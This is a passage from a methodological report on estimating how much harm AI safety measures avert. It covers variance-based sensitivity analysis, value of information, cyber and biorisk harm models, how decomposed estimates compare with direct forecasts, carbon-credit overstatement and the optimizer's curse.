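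The five variance shares add up to 85 per cent. The other 15 per cent comes from interactions, which arise because an error in one uncertain share matters more when the others are high. For example, the number of fraudsters who find a substitute for a cloned voice matters a lot if hardly any fraudster without a cloned voice gets the money, but hardly matters if nearly all of them get it anyway. This interaction, between substitution and the harm response, accounts for 8 of the 15 percentage points.

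*Higher order Sobol' indices* (Owen, Dick and Chen, 2013) explains how to split the variance of any model into a part for each input and a part for each group of inputs. The total index, in the table's fourth column, also credits each input with its interactions. Total indices overlap because each interaction counts once for every input involved (*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, 2018), so here they add up to 115 per cent. Taking logarithms removes the interactions, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The last column therefore adds up to 100 per cent, but it describes uncertainty about the logarithm of the averted harm, not about the dollar amount.

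All of these figures assume that the inputs are independent. If substitution and the harm response both depend on how many fraudsters are professionals, part of the variance belongs to both, and it can no longer be split into a separate share for each. The analyst can instead make the mix of professionals and opportunists an input and calculate its share of the variance directly.

### What it is worth to find out

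Information is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change the decision, so an input can account for a large share of the variance and still not be worth studying. The value of information is the expected gain from learning an input before deciding. Murray and colleagues suggest in their methodology paper that risk models can guide evaluators towards the largest sources of uncertainty, which is a sensible start.

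Suppose that the rule costs $60 million a year. The expected averted harm is $90 million, so without further research Parliament should pass the rule. Now suppose that it could first learn the true substitution share. With the other shares at their means, the expected averted harm is

$1,000 million × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − u) = $224 million × (1 − u)

This falls below the cost if 1 − u is below 60 ÷ 224 = 0.268, or in other words if more than 73 per cent of the remaining fraud finds a substitute. Under the distribution in the example, Beta(2, 3), the chance of that is 29.2 per cent. In those cases the rule would avert $37.8 million on average, $22.2 million less than it costs, and Parliament would save the difference by dropping it. In all other cases it would pass the rule as planned and gain nothing from knowing. The information is therefore worth

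0.292 × $22.2 million = $6.5 million a year

The same calculation for each share gives the following table.

| Share learned | Chance that Parliament drops the rule | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 29% | $6.5 million |
| Harm response | 26% | $5.6 million |
| Adoption | 6% | $0.5 million |
| Leakage | 3% | $0.2 million |
| Detection rate | 0.5% | $0.02 million |

Adoption accounts for about a sixth as much of the variance as substitution does, but learning it is worth only a twelfth as much. Adoption would change the decision only if it were below 0.47, and the analyst is fairly sure that it isn't. Learning both substitution and the harm response is worth $10.7 million, slightly less than the sum of their separate values. Learning all five shares is worth about $12 million, so the other three add little.

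The value of learning the substitution share also depends on the rule's cost. If the rule cost $20 million, the information would be worth only $0.3 million, since the rule would nearly always be worth having. At $80 million, the decision would be close and the information would be worth $14 million. Without further research, Parliament would reject the rule at $150 million. The information would then be worth $2 million, because Parliament might learn that substitutes are rare enough to justify the expense.

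Although no study reveals a share exactly, a small one can provide much of the value of knowing it. Suppose that one service introduces the checks early, and researchers trace ten fraudsters who remain shut out, each responsible for a similar amount of fraud. Beta(2, 3) is equivalent to having already seen five people, two of whom had no substitute. If k of the ten have no substitute, the new mean of 1 − u is (2 + k) ÷ 15. Parliament should drop the rule if k is 2 or less, which has a 31 per cent chance. The study is worth $3.7 million a year, more than half the value of knowing the share exactly.

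If 1 − u and r share a cause, studying that cause may be efficient. In the simple version, fraudsters are either mostly opportunists, in which case the rule averts $134 million, or mostly professionals, in which case it averts $54 million. Parliament would drop the rule only if they were mostly professionals, which would save about $6 million. The two cases are equally likely, so finding out which is true is worth about $3 million. Police could probably find out from existing files, without observing any substitution.

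If waiting for the study delays the rule by a year, Parliament loses an expected net benefit of $30 million. The study's findings, worth $6.5 million a year, would take more than four years to make up for that loss, and by then new software may have changed the substitution share. When a rule is easy to repeal, it would often be better to pass it and collect the evidence while it is in force.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

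The voice-cloning example is invented, and the ranges were chosen to illustrate the method. The most detailed analysis of this kind for AI comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateurs who send phishing emails to states that spy on each other. Each model calculates the expected annual harm as a product of four factors:

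number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team estimated every factor without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a future AI that can do all the tasks in two hacking benchmarks. They invited 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for just one model, so the nine covered only ransomware attacks against small companies.

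For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists and asking it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These errors multiplied through the chain, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

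Murray and colleagues then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase in harm from AI. The method switches the factors from their old values to their new ones in every possible order and averages what each factor adds. The same method could divide the credit between the verification rule and the banks' call-backs, which together avert $363 million. The rule would get $76 million, the average of the $90 million it averts when counted first and the $63 million it averts when counted second. The call-backs would get the other $287 million.

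The cyber models multiply their factors together, so the team took logarithms first. The order in which the factors are switched then makes no difference, and each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success by half, harm would triple. The attempts would account for ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63 per cent, of the increase, and the chance of success for the other 37 per cent.

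No single factor mattered most in all nine models. A factor's importance varied widely between them, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 lowered the expected harm. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but the team also found a technical cause. Some ranges without AI were wide, with a long tail of high values that raised the mean. The simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges for the same factors with AI, which lowered the mean. Part of the apparent fall in harm therefore came from a change in how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

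A Shapley value of this kind measures how much a factor changes, not how uncertain it is. If AI were certain to double the number of attackers, that factor could have a large Shapley value and add nothing to the uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, the team used Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of total harm with the distribution once the value of one factor is known. Delta is based on the area between the two curves, averaged over the values the factor might take. It is zero if knowing the factor's value doesn't change the distribution.

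Borgonovo's delta suits harm estimates because it reflects the whole distribution of harm, whereas a few enormous values can dominate the variance, and because it is the same whether harm is measured in dollars or in log dollars. Measures based on the whole distribution can also rank inputs differently from variance-based measures. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) gives an example in which the variance-based Sobol indices are equal for all inputs, whatever their distributions, while a measure based on the whole distribution can distinguish the inputs.

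In the nine cyber models too, none of the four factors explained enough of the distribution of total harm to dominate the uncertainty, and Murray and colleagues conclude that all four contribute similarly. If that is right, studying just one of them would not make the estimates much more precise. But most of the ranges came from the same five simulated experts, who disagreed with each other less than the human experts did and were less consistent in how they applied uncertainty. The similar contributions may partly reflect how a language model generates ranges.

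The models also leave out the factor that a safety measure would change, which is an attacker's chance of getting access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. They assume that every attacker has full access, either by getting round the safeguards or by using an open-weight model. The team says that the models could include this chance as a further factor, but omitted it because attackers could still get round the safeguards of leading models. Because the ranking excludes access, the finding that no factor dominates doesn't show how much access matters.

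Uncertainty about access would matter much more if safeguards were strong than if they were weak. Suppose weak safeguards let between 80 and 100 per cent of attackers get access, with every value equally likely. Then c² is 0.004, and access adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. If stronger safeguards lower the range to between 1 and 20 per cent, c² rises to 0.27, more than for substitution in the voice-cloning example. The two ranges are about equally wide, but the highest value in the second is twenty times the lowest.

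### A multiplier for release conditions

Anterola and colleagues do include access, in the cyber model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimate the extra harm from an AI model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, and multiply it by a factor for how the developer releases the model:

harm under a release condition = s × harm with public access

The multiplier s is 1 for public access by definition, and it is below 1 for any restriction on access. It is 2 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

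The estimate of harm with public access divides cyber crime into ten types of attack. For phishing, it assumes that there are 80 million attacks a year without AI, that AI adds 20 per cent, that 12 per cent of the extra attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $10,000. The extra harm from phishing is then $19.2 billion. The ten types together come to $67.9 billion for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. This total assumes that cyber crime does $500 billion of harm a year without AI. The study behind that figure gives a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the total is also calculated for both ends.

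| Release condition | Extra harm, baseline of $100 billion | Extra harm, baseline of $500 billion | Extra harm, baseline of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
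| Inside the company only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of damage that California's law on advanced AI uses to define a catastrophe. They treat it only as a reference point, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident, whereas the table shows annual totals made up mostly of small crimes. To get below $1 billion with the central baseline, a developer would have to reduce exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of its level with public access. The target would be 7.4 per cent with the low baseline and 0.74 per cent with the high one.

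A target of 1.5 per cent is demanding. For a measure to avert 98.5 per cent of a harm, the five shares in the chain (a, d, 1 − l, 1 − u and r) would have to average 99.7 per cent. The multiplier is easier to satisfy because it describes exposure to one model and has no term for people who switch to another company's model. That exposure can fall to almost nothing while the total harm stays much the same.

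The multiplier does include leakage, and adds it at the end:

s = access × capability retained × speed of use × failure to detect + leakage

Because leakage is added instead of multiplied, it sets a minimum that the other terms can't reduce. If theft and front companies alone came to 2 per cent of public exposure, a developer would miss the 1.5 per cent target however well it checked its customers.

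Some assumptions affect the result much more than others. Moving from the lowest baseline to the highest multiplies the harm by ten, and moving from approved customers to open weights multiplies it by more than 400. Evidence about what the AI model can do makes much less difference. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues use this rate as the chance of success for serious attacks on large companies. The total would fall from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion if the rate were two in ten, and to $49.9 billion if it were zero.

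The total is a sum, so its elasticity with respect to each part equals that part's share. Attacks on large companies account for $18 billion of the $67.9 billion, so their success rate has an elasticity of 0.27. Phishing and other cheap, common attacks account for nearly three quarters of the total. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the success rate for large companies by multiplying the stages of an attack and got 0.084, a seventh of the test result. They do not resolve this disagreement, but using the lower figure would reduce the total by only 23 per cent.

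They say their evidence is strongest for the total harm of cyber crime and weakest for release conditions. The multipliers and the effects of AI on most types of attack are their own prior estimates, and no study supports the multipliers. They chose the figures for the ten types so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, so the dominance of phishing is a modelling choice. They did not carry the uncertainty through to the results, which are single values.

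They confidently conclude that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year at any of the three baselines. That seems robust, given these assumptions about attacks, because the lowest estimate is $13.6 billion. They are right to be more careful about restricting access to approved customers. At the central baseline, the estimate for restricted access reaches $1 billion if the multipliers are a little over three times too low. Whether restricted access is acceptable depends most on the assumption about how often criminals pass the customer checks, which also has the least evidence behind it because nobody has measured that rate.

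### How the ranges decide the ranking

An input's c² depends on the width of its range, so a ranking by variance share depends on the ranges the analyst chose. Suppose a second analyst agrees with every mean in the voice-cloning example but is more confident about substitution. She describes 1 − u as Beta(20, 30) instead of Beta(2, 3), which reduces its c² from 0.25 to 0.03.

| Share | Variance share, first analyst | Variance share, second analyst |
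|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 41% | 9% |
| Harm response | 33% | 61% |
| Adoption | 6% | 12% |
| Leakage | 4% | 7% |
| Detection rate | 2% | 4% |

Substitution drops from first place to third, and the harm response's share of the variance nearly doubles, even though both analysts believe the same thing about the harm response. The second analyst's ranking is right only if she has evidence for her narrower range. An overconfident expert who gives too narrow a range can make an input look unimportant, and research money will then go to other inputs. Which policy does best can also depend on how wide the ranges are. In Commey's model of open-weight release, control did best four times as often with wide ranges as with narrow ones.

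Changing every input by the same percentage only reproduces the elasticities. Changing adoption, detection or the harm response alone by 10 per cent either way gives estimates from $81 million to $99 million. The range is $76 million to $103 million for substitution and $87 million to $92 million for leakage. Some analysts use this method to avoid choosing a range for each input, but it assumes that a 10 per cent error is equally likely for every share, which is a poor assumption here.

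How important each assumption looks also depends on how the analyst divides the chain. If she combined 1 − u and r into a single share, the fraction of the remaining fraud that disappears, it would have a c² of 0.5 and a variance share of 82 per cent. The cyber models' chance of success combines as many as 14 steps in this way. If she instead split adoption into domestic and foreign services, each part would look less important than the whole. Lists of the most important assumptions are therefore hard to compare between models that are divided differently.

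Some parts of a ranking hold for almost any range, because a share must lie between 0 and 1. The variance of a share with mean m can't exceed m(1 − m), which it reaches only if the share is always exactly 0 or 1. It follows that

c² is at most (1 − m) ÷ m

The detection rate has a mean of 0.8, so its c² can't exceed 0.25. It could cause as much uncertainty as substitution does in the example only if the filter were certain to catch either everything or nothing. The limit for 1 − u, which has a mean of 0.4, is 1.5. A factor that is probably close to 0 can therefore add much more uncertainty to a product than one that is probably close to 1. Owen and colleagues similarly find that when an event requires several unlikely conditions to hold, the least likely condition matters most. As a rough guide, an analyst who hasn't yet chosen any distributions can look first at the smallest factors in the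 chain.

She can test how much the rest of the ranking depends on her choices. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) measures how fast each index changes as the distributions of the inputs change slightly. With only five shares, repeating the calculation with each range halved and doubled in turn is enough. If the first analyst halves the standard deviation of 1 − u, its variance share falls to 17 per cent and the harm response moves into first place. She therefore can't say with much confidence which of those two matters more, but in either case each causes more of the uncertainty than adoption, leakage or detection.

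## How chained estimates compare with direct forecasts and measured outcomes

An analyst can also skip the chain and ask people how much harm they expect with and without a measure. This is quicker, and the answers may cover things the chain leaves out. The best test of either method would be to compare its estimate with the harm the measure actually averted, but hardly any AI safety measure has such a figure, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from other fields.

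### Asking experts for the total

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The researchers asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first without any assumption about AI and then under various scenarios.

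| Scenario | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in force | 0.4% |

The first safeguard is for developers to keep the weights of leading models private and block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The second is for major economies to require by law that DNA companies screen customers and orders.

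In this scenario, the baseline harm is a risk of 1.25 per cent, including 0.95 percentage points added by AI. The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 points, which is about 89 per cent of the increase from AI and 68 per cent of the baseline.

Averting 68 per cent with full adoption would require the other four factors in the chain (d, 1 − l, 1 − u and r) to average 91 per cent. If the two safeguards have separate chains and are equally effective and independent, each averts 43 per cent alone and its four factors average 81 per cent. An average that high is optimistic compared with most of the evidence on leakage and substitution, although keeping all leading weights private would remove many of the substitutes.

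These figures assume the safeguards are in force, so they don't estimate what a proposed law would achieve. A government considering a law also has to estimate who would comply. If complying developers and DNA companies account for 70 per cent of the risk, and the effect is proportional, the law averts 0.6 points instead of 0.85. Noncompliance could reduce the effect much more, since one capable model with published weights might let people avoid everyone else's safeguards. Forecasters may also infer other changes from the assumption, because if every major economy screens DNA orders, governments have probably become more careful about biology in other ways too.

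The 0.85 points is also a difference between two medians, which is not the same as the median expert's difference. Three invented experts can produce exactly the same medians:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Second expert | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.1 |
| Third expert | 5% | 0.3% | 4.7 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

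Two of the three experts think the safeguards achieve very little, but subtracting one median from the other gives 0.85. The mean difference is 1.6, nearly all of it from the third expert. To avoid this, researchers should calculate each person's difference before averaging.

### Forecasts that came true early

The experts in this study were much too slow about AI itself. Most expected that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A second capability in the survey, good answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived as well. (The forecasters of the wet-lab trial erred the other way and expected AI to help novices far more than it did.)

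The conditional forecasts implied that such news would raise the median risk from 0.3 to about 1.5 per cent, but the 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues later surveyed gave a median of 0.3 per cent for 2028, even though their question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known about the o3 result. People may also change their minds less than they predict. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate the effect of new capabilities, and perhaps of safeguards too.

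### A chain with reviewers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a chain for a narrower danger, an epidemic that one person or a very small group starts deliberately. It multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom existing defences would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. The number of deaths is a sixth input. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

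The next table compares the chained estimate with the reviewers' estimates and the direct forecast, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people plan attacks.

| Estimate | Yearly chance without new AI capabilities | Yearly chance with them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's chain | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
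| The chain's reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Williams and colleagues, all human-caused epidemics | 0.3% | 1.25–1.5% |

The direct forecast is higher, as expected, because it covers more kinds of epidemic. All three estimates give an increase of between fourfold and sevenfold. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because the reviewers could see Righetti's answer, Righetti co-authored the direct forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with both surveys.

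Righetti also reports that AI would raise expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Both numbers seem to be medians of simulated results, not means. For lognormal distributions with ranges as wide as his, the means would be about four times as high, and the increase would be closer to 50,000 deaths a year than 12,000. Comparing a chained estimate with a direct forecast can therefore be misleading if one is a median and the other is a mean.

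### Does splitting a question help?

Nobody knows the true risk of an epidemic in 2028, so these comparisons can't show which method is more accurate. Psychologists have tested both methods on questions with known answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them about quantities listed in almanacs. The researchers randomly assigned some people to estimate each quantity directly and others to estimate several parts, which the researchers then multiplied together. The table shows how far off the typical answer was, where 2 means twice or half the true value.

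| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of a television magazine | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting a question into parts improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, often enormously, but worsened them for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies. Splitting helped with all nine questions whose answers were very large and uncertain, and had no overall effect on the other six.

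They say splitting works when the total is hard to estimate, each part is easier to estimate than the total, and the errors in the parts aren't in the same direction. For the Argentine immigrants, people disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts only added errors. Errors in the same direction compound, so if two parts are each 20 per cent too high, the product is 44 per cent too high, and with five such parts it is about 150 per cent too high.

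Later work on forecasting trends supports the same conclusion, though it splits data series instead of single quantities. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum found that decomposition more than halved the error for nine series that wholly or partly met their conditions, but made little difference for three that didn't. In *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, Tessier and Armstrong (2015) report that decomposition generally reduced error by 35 per cent in earlier research.

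An AI safety measure easily meets the first condition. Substitution and the harm response may not meet the other two, because they are hard to measure and both depend on how many fraudsters are amateurs. It may be best to estimate adoption, detection and leakage separately, then directly estimate what fraction of the remaining harm would disappear.

The volunteers in the experiments were not experts, and they estimated large counts rather than small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to cause similar trouble but didn't test any, so applying their result to a risk of 0.3 per cent is an extrapolation.

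Both groups overestimated their accuracy. People who estimated directly expected 39 per cent of their answers to be within 10 per cent of the truth, but 11 per cent were. Those who estimated parts expected 33 per cent of their answers to be that close, but 9 per cent were.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks that multiplying probabilities across a list of stages is so misleading that nobody should do it. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, illustrates his view with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which meant at most 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the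 other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

The 2 per cent may have been reasonable in August, since unlikely things happen. On this account, Silver's mistake was in his estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of getting through the fifth should be well above 50 per cent. Conditional probabilities can in principle account for this, but Yudkowsky argues that people don't adjust enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.

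He also complains that people forget there may be several ways to reach a stage. And because people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, he argues, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

The effect of that caution depends on the size of the true shares. For example, an analyst might get the stages right but place every share halfway between its true value and 0.5.

| Measure | True share of harm averted | Analyst's estimate |
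|---|---|---|
| All five factors are 0.95 | 77% | 20% |
| The voice-cloning rule | 9% | 5.7% |
| All five factors are 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Chained estimates underrate very good measures the most, because a measure is very good only if every factor is close to 1, and cautious experts hesitate to give numbers that high. The estimates also overrate ineffective measures.

Leaving out a stage, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the analyst forgets substitution, the estimate for the voice-cloning rule rises from $90 million to $224 million. If the analyst also pulls the other shares towards the middle, the estimate is still $127 million, so the omission raises it more than the excess caution lowers it. Supporters of a measure have a motive to list too few losses, and sceptics have a motive to list too many.

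This is close to the defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), by a blogger whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had called an egregious example of the fallacy. The blogger points out that the probabilities in the estimate were conditional on the earlier stages, and argues that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting things to go too smoothly. The blogger agrees that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

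It also gives an everyday example where chained estimates do fairly well. A company can estimate how many people will complete a process by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. But the company can usually look up similar shares in its own records, while the substitution share for an AI measure is often a guess. The success of these company estimates is therefore limited evidence that chained estimates work for AI measures.

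### Carbon credits

Carbon credits are probably the best test of what happens when people calculate avoided harm and others later check. A developer runs a project that should reduce greenhouse gas emissions, such as protecting a forest, estimates what emissions would have been without it, and sells one credit for each tonne saved. An outside auditor checks the claim.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The researchers accepted only studies with a credible comparison, such as a randomised trial, similar land outside the project, or values from the scientific literature. The projects account for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. The researchers conclude that 812 million of these credits probably do not represent real reductions.

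| Project type | Share of claimed reductions that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% |

The two zeros are for cases where the studies found no statistically significant reduction, which Probst and colleagues count as no reduction. This may understate the real reductions. Other figures could be too high, because most of the studies checked for only some of the possible errors. For example, the deforestation figure relies on the developers' estimates of carbon per hectare, although another study found such estimates 23 to 30 per cent too high.

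Cookstove credits are calculated from a chain of estimates much like the one for averted harm. Developers multiply the share of families who use the new stove, the fuel it saves, the share of that wood that doesn't grow back, and the emissions from burning it. If four such factors are each about 1.75 times too high, the product is more than nine times too high, so an overstatement roughly as large as the one in the table doesn't require any single assumption to be absurd.

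In one randomised trial in India, 40 per cent of the families who received a new stove kept using the old one too, and firewood use did not fall significantly. Some carbon credits rely on laboratory ratings of the stoves, and others on surveys in which families may say what the developer wants to hear. Probst and colleagues consider direct metering of stove or fuel use the most accurate method.

The main error in the other projects was the baseline. Chinese wind farms that received credits were no less profitable than those built without them, so the credited farms would probably have been built anyway. American forest owners could measure themselves against the average forest in their region, which attracted owners who had been cutting less than average for decades and could sell credits without changing anything. Developers of projects to prevent deforestation chose their own comparison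 areas, and often made unrealistic forecasts of how much forest would be lost without the project.

Even careful outside researchers disagree about the baseline. Two research groups each estimated what share of the reductions claimed by 26 projects to reduce deforestation was real. One group estimated 10.5 per cent and the other 18.5 per cent, and the correlation between their results for individual projects was only 0.4.

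### How far the comparison carries to AI

An analyst shouldn't multiply an AI estimate by 0.16, the ratio found for carbon credits. Carbon developers earn money for each tonne they claim, while many people who estimate the effects of AI measures aren't directly rewarded for higher estimates. The overstatement in carbon claims also ranged from about a third of the claim to all of it, so no single correction works even within carbon markets.

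The same errors could easily recur in estimates of the harm AI safeguards prevent. A voice-cloning company that wants credit for its safeguards could count customers it would have checked anyway, just as wind developers counted wind farms they would have built anyway. It could compare itself with the most reckless service on the market, or report a filter's results on a test set rather than its results against real fraudsters. If governments began to reward companies for the harm they say they prevent, the incentive to exaggerate would be much closer to the one in carbon markets.

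Errors in AI estimates can also be harder to detect than the carbon errors were. Researchers can check cookstove estimates by measuring firewood and comparing forests. For voice fraud, they could compare losses in countries with and without the rule, though fraudsters who work across borders would blur the result. Cyber attacks have decades of incident records, but Anterola and colleagues note that no comparable database exists for biological attacks, because sophisticated modern ones have almost never happened. A chained estimate for biological risk could therefore be ten times too high, like some cookstove estimates, without outcome data revealing the error.

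### Why the best-looking estimate is probably too high

Governments and funders usually compare several measures and choose the one with the highest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, even if nobody has a motive to exaggerate, because the measure ranks first partly due to favourable errors in its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a Bayesian correction.

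Suppose three measures are all worthless, and the estimate of each one's value has an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $70 million. The highest of the three estimates will be $59 million on average, so someone who picks the measure with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by that amount on average.

The effect is weaker when the measures really differ, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. This pattern still holds in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaces some of the paper's figures because of a simulation error.

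The correction is to shrink each estimate towards what similar measures usually achieve. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values among similar measures, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose rules like the voice-cloning one avert $40 million a year on average, with a τ of $35 million. The estimate for this rule is $90 million, with a σ of $70 million. Then w is 0.2, and the corrected estimate is 40 + 0.2 × (90 − 40), or $50 million. If the rule costs $60 million a year, it no longer looks worthwhile.

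On average, the highest of ten such estimates would be about $160 million, and the measure with that estimate would avert about $64 million in harm. That is still more than the $40 million that a measure chosen at random would avert.

Shrinking lowers the figures without changing their order when every estimate has the same error and the same prior, but it can change the order when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, a second rule's estimate of $70 million, with a σ of only $20 million, shrinks to $63 million, which is higher than the shrunken estimate for the rule that started at $90 million.

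The prior is hard to set because AI measures have almost no measured outcomes to base it on, but an analyst with many estimates can partly infer it from them. If the estimates have a standard deviation of $78 million and their errors have one of $70 million, the true values must have one of about √(78² − 70²), or $34 million. This works only if the analyst judges the size of the errors correctly and the estimates are not all too high for the same reason. Shrinking ten inflated carbon-project estimates towards their average would leave that average just as inflated.

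Analysts should shrink an estimate only if they chose the range for each share without considering the record of similar measures. If they did consider it, the mean of the result already reflects that record.

### Three checks

The first check is a second chain that uses different data. The voice-cloning estimate starts from money and follows the fraudsters, but another analyst could start from telephone calls. Suppose fraudsters make 20 million cloned-voice calls a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Baseline harm is again $1,000 million. If the analyst expects the rule to reduce the calls to 18 million and the success rate to 0.95 in 1,000, losses fall to $855 million and the rule averts $145 million.

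The gap between $90 million and $145 million is modest given the uncertainty. If the two estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of $70 million, the error in their average has a standard deviation of $49 million. The second chain helps much less if both analysts relied on the same guess about fraudsters, because their errors would then be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the standard deviation is $61 million. If the estimates differed tenfold, that would be a reason to look for a mistake before averaging them.

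A direct forecast, the second check, can catch gross errors like the 33-fold mistake in Hazem's input, but only if the forecasters have some sense of how large the answer should be. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that a 1975 paper by one of them misprinted 66.5 million radio-contest entries as 66.5 billion, and that later papers repeated the number without question.

The forecasters should answer before they see the chain, unlike Righetti's reviewers, and before they see each other's answers. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, people's opinions about outbreak risk converged after they saw both the trial's results and the other forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from imitation. Forecasters also need to know whether to assume that Parliament has only passed the rule or that every service is obeying it.

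The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists domain experts, skilled forecasters and language models that simulate experts as possible sources of such estimates. Some participants worried that simulated experts are new and unproven. Simulated experts are also a poor check on a chained estimate whose inputs came from a similar model, because both may contain the same errors.

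The third check is to record a prediction for each share, with a date and a way to settle it. An analyst might predict that complying services will carry 70 per cent of the fraud in next year's police files, with an 80 per cent range of 51 to 87 per cent. The same files could settle a prediction for substitution. Recording only the total could hide two large errors that cancel out, such as adoption and leakage shares that are both too high.

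The results from one rule are weak evidence of an analyst's judgement, since even a perfectly calibrated analyst has only a 33 per cent chance of getting all five shares inside independent 80 per cent ranges. Out of 50 such ranges, about 40 should contain the measured value, and rarely fewer than 34. If only 25 do, the analyst's ranges are much too narrow, and the next estimate should start with wider ones.
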